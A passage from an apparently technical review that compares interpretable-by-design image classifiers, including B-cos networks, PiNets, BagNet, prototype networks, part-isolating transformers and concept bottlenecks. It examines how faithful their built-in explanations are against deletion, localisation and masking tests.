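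For any particular input, each cosine factor is just a number. A B-cos layer therefore multiplies its input a by a matrix W̃(a), whose rows are the unit weights scaled by those numbers. Multiplying the matrices of all L layers gives a single matrix:

$$f(x) = \tilde{W}_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde{W}_2(a_2)\,\tilde{W}_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

The contribution of input i to the logit of class c is the matrix entry W_{c,i}(x) times xᵢ. If the network has no biases, the contributions add up exactly to the logit. Böhle and colleagues use these contributions as the network's built-in explanation.

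The unit's form is also meant to influence what the network learns. No unit can output more than the length of its input, so the logits have an upper bound. The network reaches this bound only if every unit's weights line up with that unit's input. Böhle and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, which rewards a large logit for the correct class. The network can't enlarge a logit by lengthening its weights, so training favours weights that point towards patterns typical of the class. A higher B strengthens this pressure, but there is no guarantee of how well a trained network's weights will be aligned.

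Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, show why biases must also be removed from B-cos networks. When they trained small B-cos networks with biases and batch normalisation, the biases accounted for most of the gap between the two highest-scoring classes. A map of W(x)x would have omitted most of what decided the prediction, so they removed the biases from their convolutional networks.

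Some networks then learned to recreate the biases. In one ResNet-18, the edge of the image added a large positive amount to every class's logit, like the constant x₂ in the earlier example, and the object's features lowered the logits of the wrong classes. The maps reflected this computation accurately, but they had bright borders and showed little of the object. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training targets so that a wrong class needed a logit of zero instead of a strongly negative one.

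Their vision transformers don't have the full guarantee because they add a learned position vector to each image patch. This vector acts as a bias, which the map of pixel contributions leaves out.

### Is an exact linear summary an explanation?

Böhle and colleagues write that W(x) "faithfully summarises the network computations". A summary that is faithful in this sense can still assign zero contribution to an input that affects the output. In the two-input unit above, the matrix is (0, 0.8), so x₁ contributes 0 and x₂ contributes 3.2. Setting x₁ to zero leaves the input (0, 4), which lines up perfectly with the weight, and the output rises from 3.2 to 4.

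The table compares the built-in contributions with other attributions for the same unit, using zero as the baseline. Input times gradient and integrated gradients give the same result because a B-cos unit's output also scales with its input.

| | Built-in contribution | Input times gradient, integrated gradients | SHAP | Drop in output after setting the input to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 3 | 0 | −1.15 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
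| x₂ = 4 | 3.2 | 4.35 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Sum | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

All three attributions add up exactly to the output, so exactness gives no reason to prefer one of them.

Any network's output for a non-zero input can be written exactly as a weighted sum of the input values. For a function f and input x, if the coefficient of input i is f(x)xᵢ/‖x‖², the products of the coefficients and inputs add up to f(x). Each pixel's contribution is then proportional to its squared brightness, whatever the network computed. A linear formula that reproduces the output for one image therefore does not explain how the network computed it, unless there is some further connection between the coefficients and the computation.

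The B-cos coefficients have such a tie because they come from the network's own multiplications, but the coefficients of ordinary networks have it too. A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise, which is also an input-dependent linear step. *FaCT* (2025) points out that the same holds for any piecewise-linear function, and *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) writes networks with attention and normalisation in the same form. For a ReLU network without biases, the exact linear summary is input times gradient. Böhle and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that ReLU networks have accurate linear summaries, but added that these summaries are hard for people to read and do badly in tests.

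*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that shows what such a summary omits. It splits the derivative of a layer into the linear map that the layer applies to its input and a term for how that map changes with the input. In a ReLU network the second part is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the input doesn't turn any unit on or off, but in a B-cos network it isn't. The gradient of the example unit, (−0.384, 1.088), is the sum of the map (0, 0.8) and a remainder of (−0.384, 0.288), so the entire effect of x₁ is in the remainder.

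Wróbel and colleagues discard this remainder on purpose, because it can vary wildly between nearly identical images. They want to know which transformation the network applied to this image, not how sensitive it is to tiny changes. That question is legitimate, but a user who asks what would happen without an object needs to know how the map would change. *SIC* (2025), which proposes an image classifier built on B-cos layers, also treats W(x) as fixed for the given image when it derives the axioms of integrated gradients for B-cos explanations. Fixing W(x) makes the function linear, and nearly every attribution method is correct for linear functions.

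The network's remaining flexibility is in the coefficients, each of which can depend on the whole image through every layer, in a way learned during training. In the B-cos vision transformers, the values treated as fixed in the summary include the attention weights. The map therefore shows how much a patch contributed to the logit, but not why the network attended to that patch.

The best available reply, which *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) makes explicitly, is that B-cos coefficients mean something that a ReLU network's coefficients don't. A B-cos unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, so large coefficients should indicate patterns the network has learned to detect. On this view, the case for B-cos layers depends on whether the weights actually align with such patterns and whether that alignment improves the explanations, because the exact sum alone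 doesn't make an explanation informative.

### Does alignment improve explanations?

Böhle, Singh and colleagues isolated the effect of B by training the same network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with B set to values from 1 to 2.5. They built each unit from two B-cos units and passed on the larger output, so the network could work even at B = 1, where it is an ordinary piecewise-linear network. The linear summary exists at every value of B, but its localisation score in the grid pointing game rose markedly as B increased. The improvement must therefore come from the values of the summary's coefficients.

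The head experiments by Gairola and colleagues support the same conclusion. The linear summary had the same form for both heads, but the built-in B-cos explanations were far better localised with one than with the other.

On ImageNet, Böhle, Singh and colleagues compared the B-cos networks' built-in explanations with integrated gradients, applied to both the B-cos networks and ordinary networks of the same type. The table gives localisation scores in per cent. A map that spread attribution evenly would score about 11% in the first four rows and 25% for the vision transformer, which was tested on smaller grids.

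| Network type | Built-in B-cos explanation | Integrated gradients, B-cos network | Integrated gradients, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 91.3 | 57.7 | 27.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ViT-B | 74.6 | 55.2 | 42.1 |

The last two columns matter most for post hoc explanation because they show that one method does much better on the constrained network. Böhle, Singh and colleagues report that other post hoc methods also improved.

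But the B-cos networks also had a different training loss, and earlier results from Gairola and colleagues suggest that this matters a lot. With integrated gradients on a ResNet-50, changing only the head's loss or only the backbone raised localisation by at most 14 points, while changing both raised it by 72. This fits the alignment argument, which requires both a loss that rewards large logits and units that produce them only when aligned.

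These are all localisation scores, and there is less evidence from deletion. In the 2024 benchmark, the built-in explanation of a B-cos ResNet-50 had an IDSDS of 0.314, compared with 0.255 for the best general method on an ordinary ResNet-50. That comparison changes both the network and the explanation. A correlation of 0.314 is also modest for contributions that add up exactly to the logit. This may be because deleting one patch changes the coefficients of all the others, as the two-input unit illustrates.

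The B-cos network also depended more on individual patches. Deleting the patch that mattered most cut its accuracy by about 38 percentage points, compared with about 23 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Large effects should be easier to rank than small ones, which might account for part of the B-cos network's lead.

### Newer tests on text, graphs and X-rays

*B-cos LM* (2025) converts BERT and related language models into B-cos classifiers and measures how far the prediction falls when the words each explanation ranks highest are removed. The built-in explanations beat post hoc methods applied to the same B-cos model. They also beat the strongest post hoc method on conventional models by an average of 14.63 points, but this comparison across architectures is harder to interpret because the models may respond differently to missing words.

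Groß and colleagues extend B-cos layers to graph networks, which process nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer adds up the values of a node's neighbours and passes the result through B-cos units. It has to use a sum because a sum is linear, which preserves the single-matrix summary. The prediction then splits exactly into one contribution per atom.

In one test of B-cos graph networks, each molecule includes an added benzene ring with two halogen atoms. The class depends on which halogen is used and where the two atoms sit on the ring, so the correct explanation should consist of eight atoms, six carbons and two halogens. Across the synthetic and chemical datasets, B-cos contributions matched the known relevant parts better than integrated gradients and GNNExplainer, a post hoc method that searches for a small explanatory subgraph. They also did better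 than GSAT, a graph network that learns to select relevant parts as it predicts. The post hoc methods explained ordinary graph networks, so this comparison again changed both the network and the explanation method. A network might also recognise the pattern from fewer than eight atoms, in which case a faithful explanation would score lower for leaving some out.

In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) trained B-cos networks to detect pneumonia and found a strong grid artifact across the built-in maps. The grid came from layers that halve the resolution by keeping only every second position. Without a filter beforehand, this step turns fine detail into a false coarse pattern (aliasing), which enters the coefficients and so appears in the map.

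The grid in the explanation was faithful, because the network did weight the pixels that way. Arya and colleagues removed it by adding a filter to the network before each reduction in resolution. Blurring the finished map instead would have made it look better but hidden a property of the network.

Either of two filters made a ResNet-50's attribution maps clearer and raised their overlap with boxes drawn around signs of pneumonia from 4.7% to about 10%. But the share of positive attribution inside the boxes fell from 24.1% to 20–21%. Both are measures of localisation and don't show whether the maps are faithful to the model.

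### Networks that compute the explanation last

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, argue that an explanation should directly construct the prediction through a simple operation on features that people understand. They object to where the linear step occurs in B-cos networks. The first layer multiplies the pixels by weights, and the network's linear form appears only when someone collapses all the later layers into one matrix, so in their view the explanation doesn't immediately precede the prediction.

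Their alternative is a pseudo-linear model, which ends with the linear step:

$$\hat{y} = a + \sum_i \pi_i(x)\, z_i$$

Here the zᵢ are features people can interpret, such as pixels, and the πᵢ(x) are coefficients that a neural network computes from the whole input. Lobet and Chiaromonte call the final multiplication a "second look", because the network uses the image once to compute the coefficients and again when it multiplies them by the pixels. Their design, the PiNet, has an encoder that extracts features from the image and a decoder that turns those features into a map of coefficients.

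The guarantee has the same limit as the one for B-cos networks. Setting a pixel to zero only in the final multiplication lowers the output by exactly that pixel's contribution. But removing the pixel from the image also changes the encoder's input, which may change every coefficient. Lobet and Chiaromonte acknowledge that their design moves the black box from the features to the coefficients.

One of their experiments shows that the form alone guarantees little. They generated images with up to four simple shapes and trained networks to detect whether any was a triangle. Since they knew which pixels belonged to triangles, they scored each map by multiplying the share of relevant signal it captured by the share of irrelevant signal it filtered out. A PiNet with a very simple decoder classified the images with high accuracy, but its maps scored close to chance.

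Once the encoder has computed the answer, the decoder can spread it over the pixels in any pattern that gives the right total. The coefficients then produce the prediction, as the definition requires, but the user can't learn from them where the triangle is. Lobet and Chiaromonte confirmed this weakness in a further test. When they multiplied each image by its map and classified the result again, accuracy fell sharply.

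Other PiNets had a convolutional decoder, which enlarges the feature maps step by step and keeps their spatial layout. Their maps picked out the triangles, although the training data didn't include the triangles' locations. Without any adjustment, these maps scored higher than Grad-CAM on an ordinary network. After Lobet and Chiaromonte chose the best cut-off for ignoring weak attributions, PiNets matched Grad-CAM only with extra techniques, such as averaging several networks. Training with the correct maps for 25 images, 3% of the training set, improved the explanations substantially.

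The PiNet was also tested on a harder task, mapping floods from satellite images. Its only training label for each image was the total flooded area, yet its coefficient maps overlapped with the flooded regions by 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network with the same encoder and decoder reached 0.332 after training on labels for every pixel.

All these PiNets satisfy the same guarantee by construction, so the guarantee can't be why only some of the maps were useful. The decoder caused this difference by restricting how the free part could produce its coefficients.

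That gives defenders of B-cos networks a reply to the objection. The equation is the same whether the multiplication by the pixels comes first or last, and the PiNet with the simple decoder meets the demand for immediate precedence without explaining anything. B-cos layers restrict every step that produces a coefficient, whereas a PiNet's encoder can use any arithmetic. Lobet and Chiaromonte could answer that nobody can follow a product of 50 matrices. They could add that alignment results from training and can fail, as it seems to have done for the poorly localised head in Gairola and colleagues' experiments. Lobet and Chiaromonte compared PiNets with Grad-CAM but not with B-cos networks, so it remains open which restriction produces coefficients that better predict the effect of changing the image.

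## What changes when each unit sees only part of the image?

In a B-cos network or a PiNet, one pixel's contribution can depend on every other pixel. Designers can rule out much of this dependence by limiting each unit's receptive field, the region of the input that can affect it. This limit does not constrain what the layers learn from the pixels within that region.

### Why deep units depend on the whole image

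A unit in a first convolutional layer with filters three pixels wide depends on a square three pixels wide. A unit in the second layer combines three neighbouring first-layer positions in each direction, so it depends on a square five pixels wide. In general, suppose the filters in layer l have width k_l, and neighbouring positions in the layer below are j_{l−1} input pixels apart. The receptive field then has width

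$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, j_{l-1}$$

Over three layers of this kind, the receptive field grows from 3 to 5 to 7 pixels wide. If each layer also keeps only every second position, the spacing doubles each time and the widths become 3, 7 and 15. The receptive field usually covers the whole image after dozens of layers, whereas in a vision transformer it does so after a single attention block.

A unit's receptive field contains every pixel that can affect its output, but after training, most of those pixels may have little or no effect. The part that matters in practice, called the effective receptive field, depends on the trained weights, so researchers have to measure it.

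### BagNet

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, replaced most of the three-pixel filters in a ResNet-50 with filters one pixel wide. With k = 1, the formula above adds nothing to the receptive field. Depending on the version, each of the final features depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network turns each patch x_p into a vector of 2,048 features h(x_p), applies the same linear classifier to every patch, and averages the results over all N patches:

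$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p v_c \cdot h(x_p)$$

Class activation mapping uses the same sum, but in an ordinary ResNet the features at a position may depend on the whole image. In BagNet-33, the evidence at each position comes from a known square of 33 × 33 pixels.

When each unit sees only part of the image, some of the features the network relies on are easy to discover. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, from fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. BagNet-33 classified a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and the patches with the most evidence for the apple showed the edges of green cucumber pieces.

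The sum also guarantees that changes to distant parts of the image don't interact. Let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be changes to separate regions more than 33 pixels apart. Then

$$z_c(x) - z_c\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(z_c(x) - z_c(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

This holds because no 33-pixel window contains more than one of the changes. The small window size also prevents the network from detecting how parts fit together, so a picture of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

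Brendel and Bethge tested how closely this equation holds for ordinary networks by masking patches separately and then together. VGG-16 showed few interactions between image parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. This may help explain why, in the benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, attributions scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and were worse on deeper ResNets.

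BagNet's heatmaps also did well on other networks. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 highest-ranked squares, each eight pixels wide, and measured the probability of the leading class. For a ResNet-50, that probability averaged 0.29 with BagNet-33's heatmaps and 0.49 with integrated gradients computed on the ResNet-50 itself. BagNet-33's heatmaps can't describe how another network computes its output, so they must have succeeded because both networks rely on similar places in the image. A heatmap can therefore do well on a deletion test by correctly guessing where the evidence is.

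### Why single deletions suit BagNet

On their single-deletion test, the IDSDS, Hesse and colleagues measured 0.797 for BagNet-33, far above the 0.314 of the B-cos ResNet-50.

Much of this lead arises because the logit is a sum of the windows' evidence. The test divides an image 224 pixels wide into 16 patches, each 56 pixels wide, and deletes one. Windows that don't touch the deleted patch keep the same evidence, so the drop in the logit comes only from windows that do. Windows entirely inside the patch now contain only zeros, so their evidence takes the same value whichever patch the test deletes. That value therefore has little effect on the ranking of the drops.

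Windows that cross the edge of the patch keep the score from being perfect. BagNet-33's windows are eight pixels apart, so a patch away from the image border fully contains only nine windows but overlaps 121. The free layers may respond to a partly deleted window in ways that its original evidence doesn't predict.

Single-deletion tests treat patches as if they acted independently, which is nearly true in BagNet. BagNet's score is still a real advantage for anyone who wants to know which region matters most. The size of the effects can't explain the score, because deleting the most important patch lowered BagNet-33's accuracy by only 13 percentage points, a smaller drop than in the ordinary ResNet-50 or the B-cos network.

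But the test provides little evidence about BagNet's free part. The deleted patches are wider than the windows, so the ranking doesn't depend on which pixels within a window produced the window's evidence. Attributing that evidence to individual pixels would require a post hoc method, and the small receptive field doesn't guarantee that the method would be faithful.

### Prototype networks

Prototype networks combine an interpretable last stage with an unconstrained backbone. They classify an image by comparing its features with prototypes, which are feature vectors taken from training images. Two well-known designs, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, learn a set of reference vectors during training and replace each with the nearest feature vector from a training image, so people can look up the image it came from.

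For a new image, the network measures the distance d between a prototype and the features at each position, and turns it into a similarity:

$$s_{\text{ProtoPNet}} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}, \qquad s_{\text{ProtoTree}} = e^{-d^2}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. In ProtoTree, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.90, and a squared distance of 2 gives 0.14. The similarities at all positions form the prototype's similarity map, often a 7 × 7 grid. The network keeps only the largest value in each map. ProtoPNet takes a weighted sum of these values to get the logit, while ProtoTree uses them to choose a path through a decision tree.

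Anyone can see from this last stage which prototypes counted towards the prediction. To show what matched, the software places a patch of the new image beside the patch of the training image it is said to resemble. Finding those patches is a separate post hoc step. ProtoPNet enlarges the similarity map to the size of the image by smooth interpolation and draws a box around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. ProtoTree sets every position except the best match to zero before enlarging the map.

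Like a stretched class activation map, both methods rely on the assumption that positions in the feature map match places in the image. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that most earlier prototype networks had a mean receptive field of 100%, so every position could depend on every pixel. The lowest figure was about 70%. They point out that swapping the rows and columns of the feature map is enough to break the match. Since the head keeps only the largest similarity, such a swap would move the highlighted boxes without changing any prediction.

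Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) call this problem spatial explanation misalignment in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. The assumption that each position in a prototype network's feature map corresponds to a small region of the image still appears in *Personalized Interpretability* (2025).

### An audit of the enlarged maps

In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested whether the enlarged maps point to the right pixels. They used CUB-200-2011 (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species) and Stanford Cars (16,185 photographs of 196 car models). They trained ProtoTree on whole bird photographs and ProtoPNet on photographs cropped to the bird.

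Xu-Darme and colleagues compared enlargement with two methods that trace the similarity score back through the backbone. The first, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. They used ten copies and multiplied the result by the input. The second, prototypical relevance propagation, comes from *This looks more like that* (2021). It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to start from a prototype's similarity score instead of a logit. A special rule passes this score through the layer that compares features with prototypes, and the usual rules then carry it down to the pixels.

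Xu-Darme and colleagues blacked out the pixels each method ranked highest, in steps of 0.1% of the image, and recorded how much of the original similarity remained at the same position. They stopped at 2% to limit the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the average fraction of similarity remaining for patches in test images, so lower is better.

| Network, backbone and images | Enlargement | SmoothGrad | Relevance propagation | Random ranking |
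|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Enlargement did worst of the three methods in every row, and on ProtoTree it was only slightly better than a random ranking. The gaps were smaller on cropped birds, probably because the bird fills so much of the picture that even an imprecise box is likely to include some of the right pixels.

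The choice of method also changed what ProtoTree appeared to have learned. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it lay inside the bird's outline. With enlargement, the standard method, 35.4% of the prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test images counted as background. SmoothGrad reduced these figures to 8.7% and 14.5%, and relevance propagation to 0.5% for both. Someone relying on enlargement might have rejected the network for comparing tree branches, even though it mostly compared birds.

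Overlap with the bird measures only localisation, but the deletion results provide independent evidence that relevance propagation comes closer to showing what the network uses. Better methods can still suggest that the network uses the background. With a VGG-19 backbone, 16.6% of ProtoPNet's test patches counted as background under relevance propagation. Enlargement can also hide a real bias, such as reliance on a watermark. *This looks more like that* showed this for ProtoPNet, according to the longer version of the audit, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*.

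Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the deletions to 10% of the image. The similarity for ProtoPNet prototypes with a ResNet-50 fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the pixels had been deleted. For ProtoTree, this took about 7%. They interpret these areas as rough sizes of the effective receptive field, which would make it far smaller than the theoretical one. These estimates may be too low, because deleting only some of the pixels behind a match can be enough to destroy it.

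Even when the box is correct, a person may see no meaningful similarity between two patches with similar features. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that comparing feature vectors is not enough to make a network interpretable.

### Restricting the backbone instead

Carmichael and colleagues instead restricted the backbone so that a prototype can depend only on a limited region of the image. Their design, PixPNet, takes features from an intermediate layer of a standard network, before the receptive field has grown too large. They tested many such layers on a small image collection to find receptive fields that were about the size of an object part and still allowed good classification.

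An algorithm then works out exactly which pixels each unit can depend on, called its receptive field. It represents each field as a range of rows, columns and colour channels. For example, a unit in row 3 and column 3 of a layer with 5×5 filters depends on rows 1 to 5 and columns 1 to 5 of its input. The algorithm carries these ranges through every layer of the network. To draw a heatmap, it fills each position's receptive field with that position's similarity score, and keeps the higher score where two fields overlap.

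To compare heatmaps, Carmichael and colleagues started from an image of random noise and restored the original pixels, beginning with those ranked highest. The table shows the percentage of pixels they had to restore before the similarity score recovered. The available code for relevance propagation worked only with ResNets.

| Backbone | Mean receptive field | Exact receptive fields | Enlargement | Relevance propagation |
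|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cut early | 15.4% | 4.1% | 96.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, cut later | 69.8% | 72.8% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| VGG-16, cut early | 15.7% | 7.0% | 35.5% | not tested |
| VGG-16, cut later | 52.5% | 32.0% | 55.5% | not tested |

Exact receptive fields did best in every case, but the test favors them, much as single deletions favor BagNet. Restoring every pixel in a position's receptive field must restore that position's similarity score, because no other pixels can affect it. Recovery should therefore need no more pixels than the best match's receptive field contains. The ResNet-50 needed slightly more than the mean receptive field size, perhaps because the mean includes positions near the edge, where the border cuts the receptive field short.

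Relevance propagation did worse than enlargement on the ResNet-50, the reverse of the audit's result. The two tests measure different things. Xu-Darme and colleagues removed a few pixels from a nearly intact photograph, while Carmichael and colleagues started with noise, which is very unlike the network's training data. A method could find the pixels whose removal destroys a match without finding all the pixels needed to recreate it.

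The exact map rules out every pixel outside the box, but it doesn't rank the pixels inside, since they all get the same score from that position. If the box contains both a bird's head and a branch, the user can't tell from the map which one matched. The map also rules out fewer pixels as the receptive field grows. PixPNet's most accurate version has a mean receptive field of 100%, so its box is the whole image.

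Relevance propagation, by contrast, works on an already trained network and can pick out individual pixels, but it isn't guaranteed to be right. Designers can combine the two approaches by limiting the region each unit sees and then using a post hoc method inside that region. *ProtoMask* (2025) does this with segmentation masks, which divide the image into regions. Each prototype depends on only one region, and the heatmap can't extend beyond it. Any errors of the post hoc method then stay within a region known to be relevant.

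### What relevance propagation misses

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) used relevance propagation to examine ProtoPNet and two later designs, ProtoPool and PIPNet. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes. PIPNet treats each feature map as a prototype instead of using separate prototype vectors, and its training encourages two altered views of the same patch to activate the same prototype.

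The completeness test adds noise to everything outside the box that relevance propagation highlights. If the box contains all the relevant pixels, the similarity score and the position of the best match should hardly change. The boxes were most complete for PIPNet, but ProtoPNet's prototypes responded to wider areas than relevance propagation showed.

Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the method works better when the features are disentangled, meaning that different features respond to different things. If so, training for disentangled features could make the free part easier to explain without limiting receptive fields. The pattern is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three designs, which differ in many other ways.

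The apparent background bias did not always disappear under relevance propagation. ProtoPool's prototypes still often highlighted the background in the bird and car photographs. ProtoPNet's pruning step is meant to remove background prototypes, but on birds it removed only about 108 of 2,000 and barely changed how much the rest overlapped the background. Most prototypes in all three designs also matched several different body parts across images. Better training might reduce these problems, since Schlinge and colleagues used smaller feature vectors or coarser feature maps than the original designs and got lower accuracy than first reported.

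### Isolating the parts of a vision transformer

Limiting filter widths doesn't help with transformers, because attention connects all the patches. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measures how much part-based transformers depend on these connections. Its isolation audit runs each region that an explanation refers to through the transformer with all other patches removed.

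They also replaced each region with the average colour and measured the rank correlation between the regions' claimed contributions and the effects of removing them. The table shows results on bird photographs for three prototype or part-based designs, the Sum-of-Parts network of You and colleagues, and IsoPartFormer, which Tomczyk and colleagues propose.

| Network | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, regions isolated | Accuracy, retrained in isolation | Rank correlation |
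|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 0.17 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 0.34 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | – | – | isolated by design | 0.94 |

Some of the loss in accuracy has causes other than missing information. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy after retraining, so much of its initial loss must have come from unfamiliar inputs. ProtoViT's regions may be too small, since it reached 44.8% in isolation when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it their own, larger parts. But a direct test confirms that attention carries evidence between regions. After they replaced a part with the average colour, ProtoPNet's evidence score for that part was still 84% of the original.

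Encoding groups of patches separately isn't enough to make their scores faithful if removing a group can change which groups the network selects. Sum-of-Parts encodes its groups separately and lost little accuracy, but its scores barely predicted the effect of removing a group, probably because the selection changed.

IsoPartFormer divides each object into six parts that keep the same meaning across images, such as the head of a bird. It encodes each part separately and each pair of parts together, and the logit is the exact sum of the part and pair terms. Its high correlation partly reflects this additive form, as with BagNet, and the models it was compared with were not trained on images with missing regions.

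Tomczyk and colleagues avoided most of these problems in one comparison, which kept the same frozen backbone and division into parts and changed only whether the parts could exchange information. Isolating the parts raised the rank correlation from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the constraint itself made the part scores more faithful. When they instead trained the last blocks further with full attention, the correlation fell to 0.31, so ordinary training made the explanations worse.

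The guarantee takes the outlines of the parts as given. The network weights each part by its share of the object's area, so removing one part can still slightly alter the other parts' terms if the outlines change. How the transformer turns the pixels of a head into evidence for a species also remains unexplained.

Knowing which part of an image the evidence came from doesn't tell a user what it represents. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tests this with a BagNet-33 backbone trained to detect named features of birds. Even with 33-pixel windows, a unit could predict its named feature accurately while responding most strongly somewhere else on the bird. The network scored 0.42 on a measure of how often the strongest response fell near the right body part when its training labels described whole species, and 0.48 when they described individual photographs.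 The receptive field was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the labels.

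## Does a layer of named concepts help explain the layers before it?

In the concept bottleneck that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, an unrestricted network called the encoder turns an image into scores for named variables such as "red wing". A simple layer, usually linear, then predicts the class from those scores alone. Training requires images that people have labelled with both the class and the concepts.

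Suppose a model scores three concepts for a photograph of a bird and computes the logit for "northern cardinal" from them:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| White belly | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 |

The logit is 4.9. If a person sees that the wing is brown and sets the "red wing" score to 0, the logit falls by 3.6, whatever the encoder has learned. But the table doesn't show why the encoder gave "red wing" a score of 0.9. It may have responded to the wing, to a red crest or to snow in the background. Finding out requires a post hoc method that starts from the concept score instead of the logit.

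The names do make such an attribution easier to check. Evidence for "red wing" should come from the wing, whereas nobody knows in advance which pixels should matter for "cardinal".

### Where saliency maps place the concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, ran this check on models with 112-concept bottlenecks, trained on the CUB bird photographs. They trained some models jointly, with one loss that combined concept and label errors. For others, they trained the encoder to predict the concepts and separately trained the last layer to predict the label from the true concept values.

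They then traced concept scores back to the pixels with plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. All the images came from the training set, and both models had correctly predicted the concepts shown. For both kinds of training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg.

Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing saliency methods might be unsuited to concept bottlenecks. They had good reason, because plain gradients and integrated gradients did badly in the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues. A method that highlights the whole bird for every concept score would produce the same maps even if the encoder used only the wing. The maps also come from a handful of examples, without a count of how often they are wrong. To tell a bad map from an encoder that uses the whole bird, researchers have to change the image and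 see how the concept score changes.

### Changing the image inside and outside the named part

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this with three measures in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024). They define a concept's local region L_j(x) as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine concept j in image x. Let g_j(x) be the encoder's score for that concept, between 0 and 1, and let k be the number of concepts.

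Their worst-case measure searches for the change outside the region that moves the score most:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ |g_j(x') - g_j(x)|, \qquad x' = x \text{ inside } L_j(x)$$

The intervention measure uses the same expression, but x′ must be another image from the dataset in which concept j has the same true value, which keeps the inputs realistic. The masking measure covers a region with a constant colour and records the average change in the score, once for the concept's own region and once for the regions of other concepts that don't overlap with it. If an encoder relies on the right region, its score should change a lot when that region is masked and hardly at all when the others are.

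Raman and colleagues began with artificial images that have one to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shape at one position carries no information about the others, so using the other positions doesn't help an encoder predict it. They trained encoders with three to seven convolutional layers, and all of them predicted every concept perfectly. But the worst-case change was at least 0.4 for every encoder and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. Depth seemed to be the cause, because seven-layer encoders did just as badly when they held the number of parameters or the receptive field constant. Depth had no such effect in fully connected encoders.

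This kind of search can produce very strange images, so the masking results are more relevant to ordinary use. The table includes three variants of the standard bottleneck. A concept embedding model represents each concept with a vector as well as a score, and a probabilistic bottleneck uses a distribution over such vectors. A label-free bottleneck needs no human concept labels.

| Images | Model | Change when the concept's own region is masked | Change when another region is masked |
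|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | Standard, seven layers | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial shapes | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds (CUB) | Standard, seven layers | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds (CUB) | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds (CUB) | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds (CUB) | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes (COCO) | Standard, seven layers | 0.144 | 0.095 |
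| Everyday scenes (COCO) | Probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

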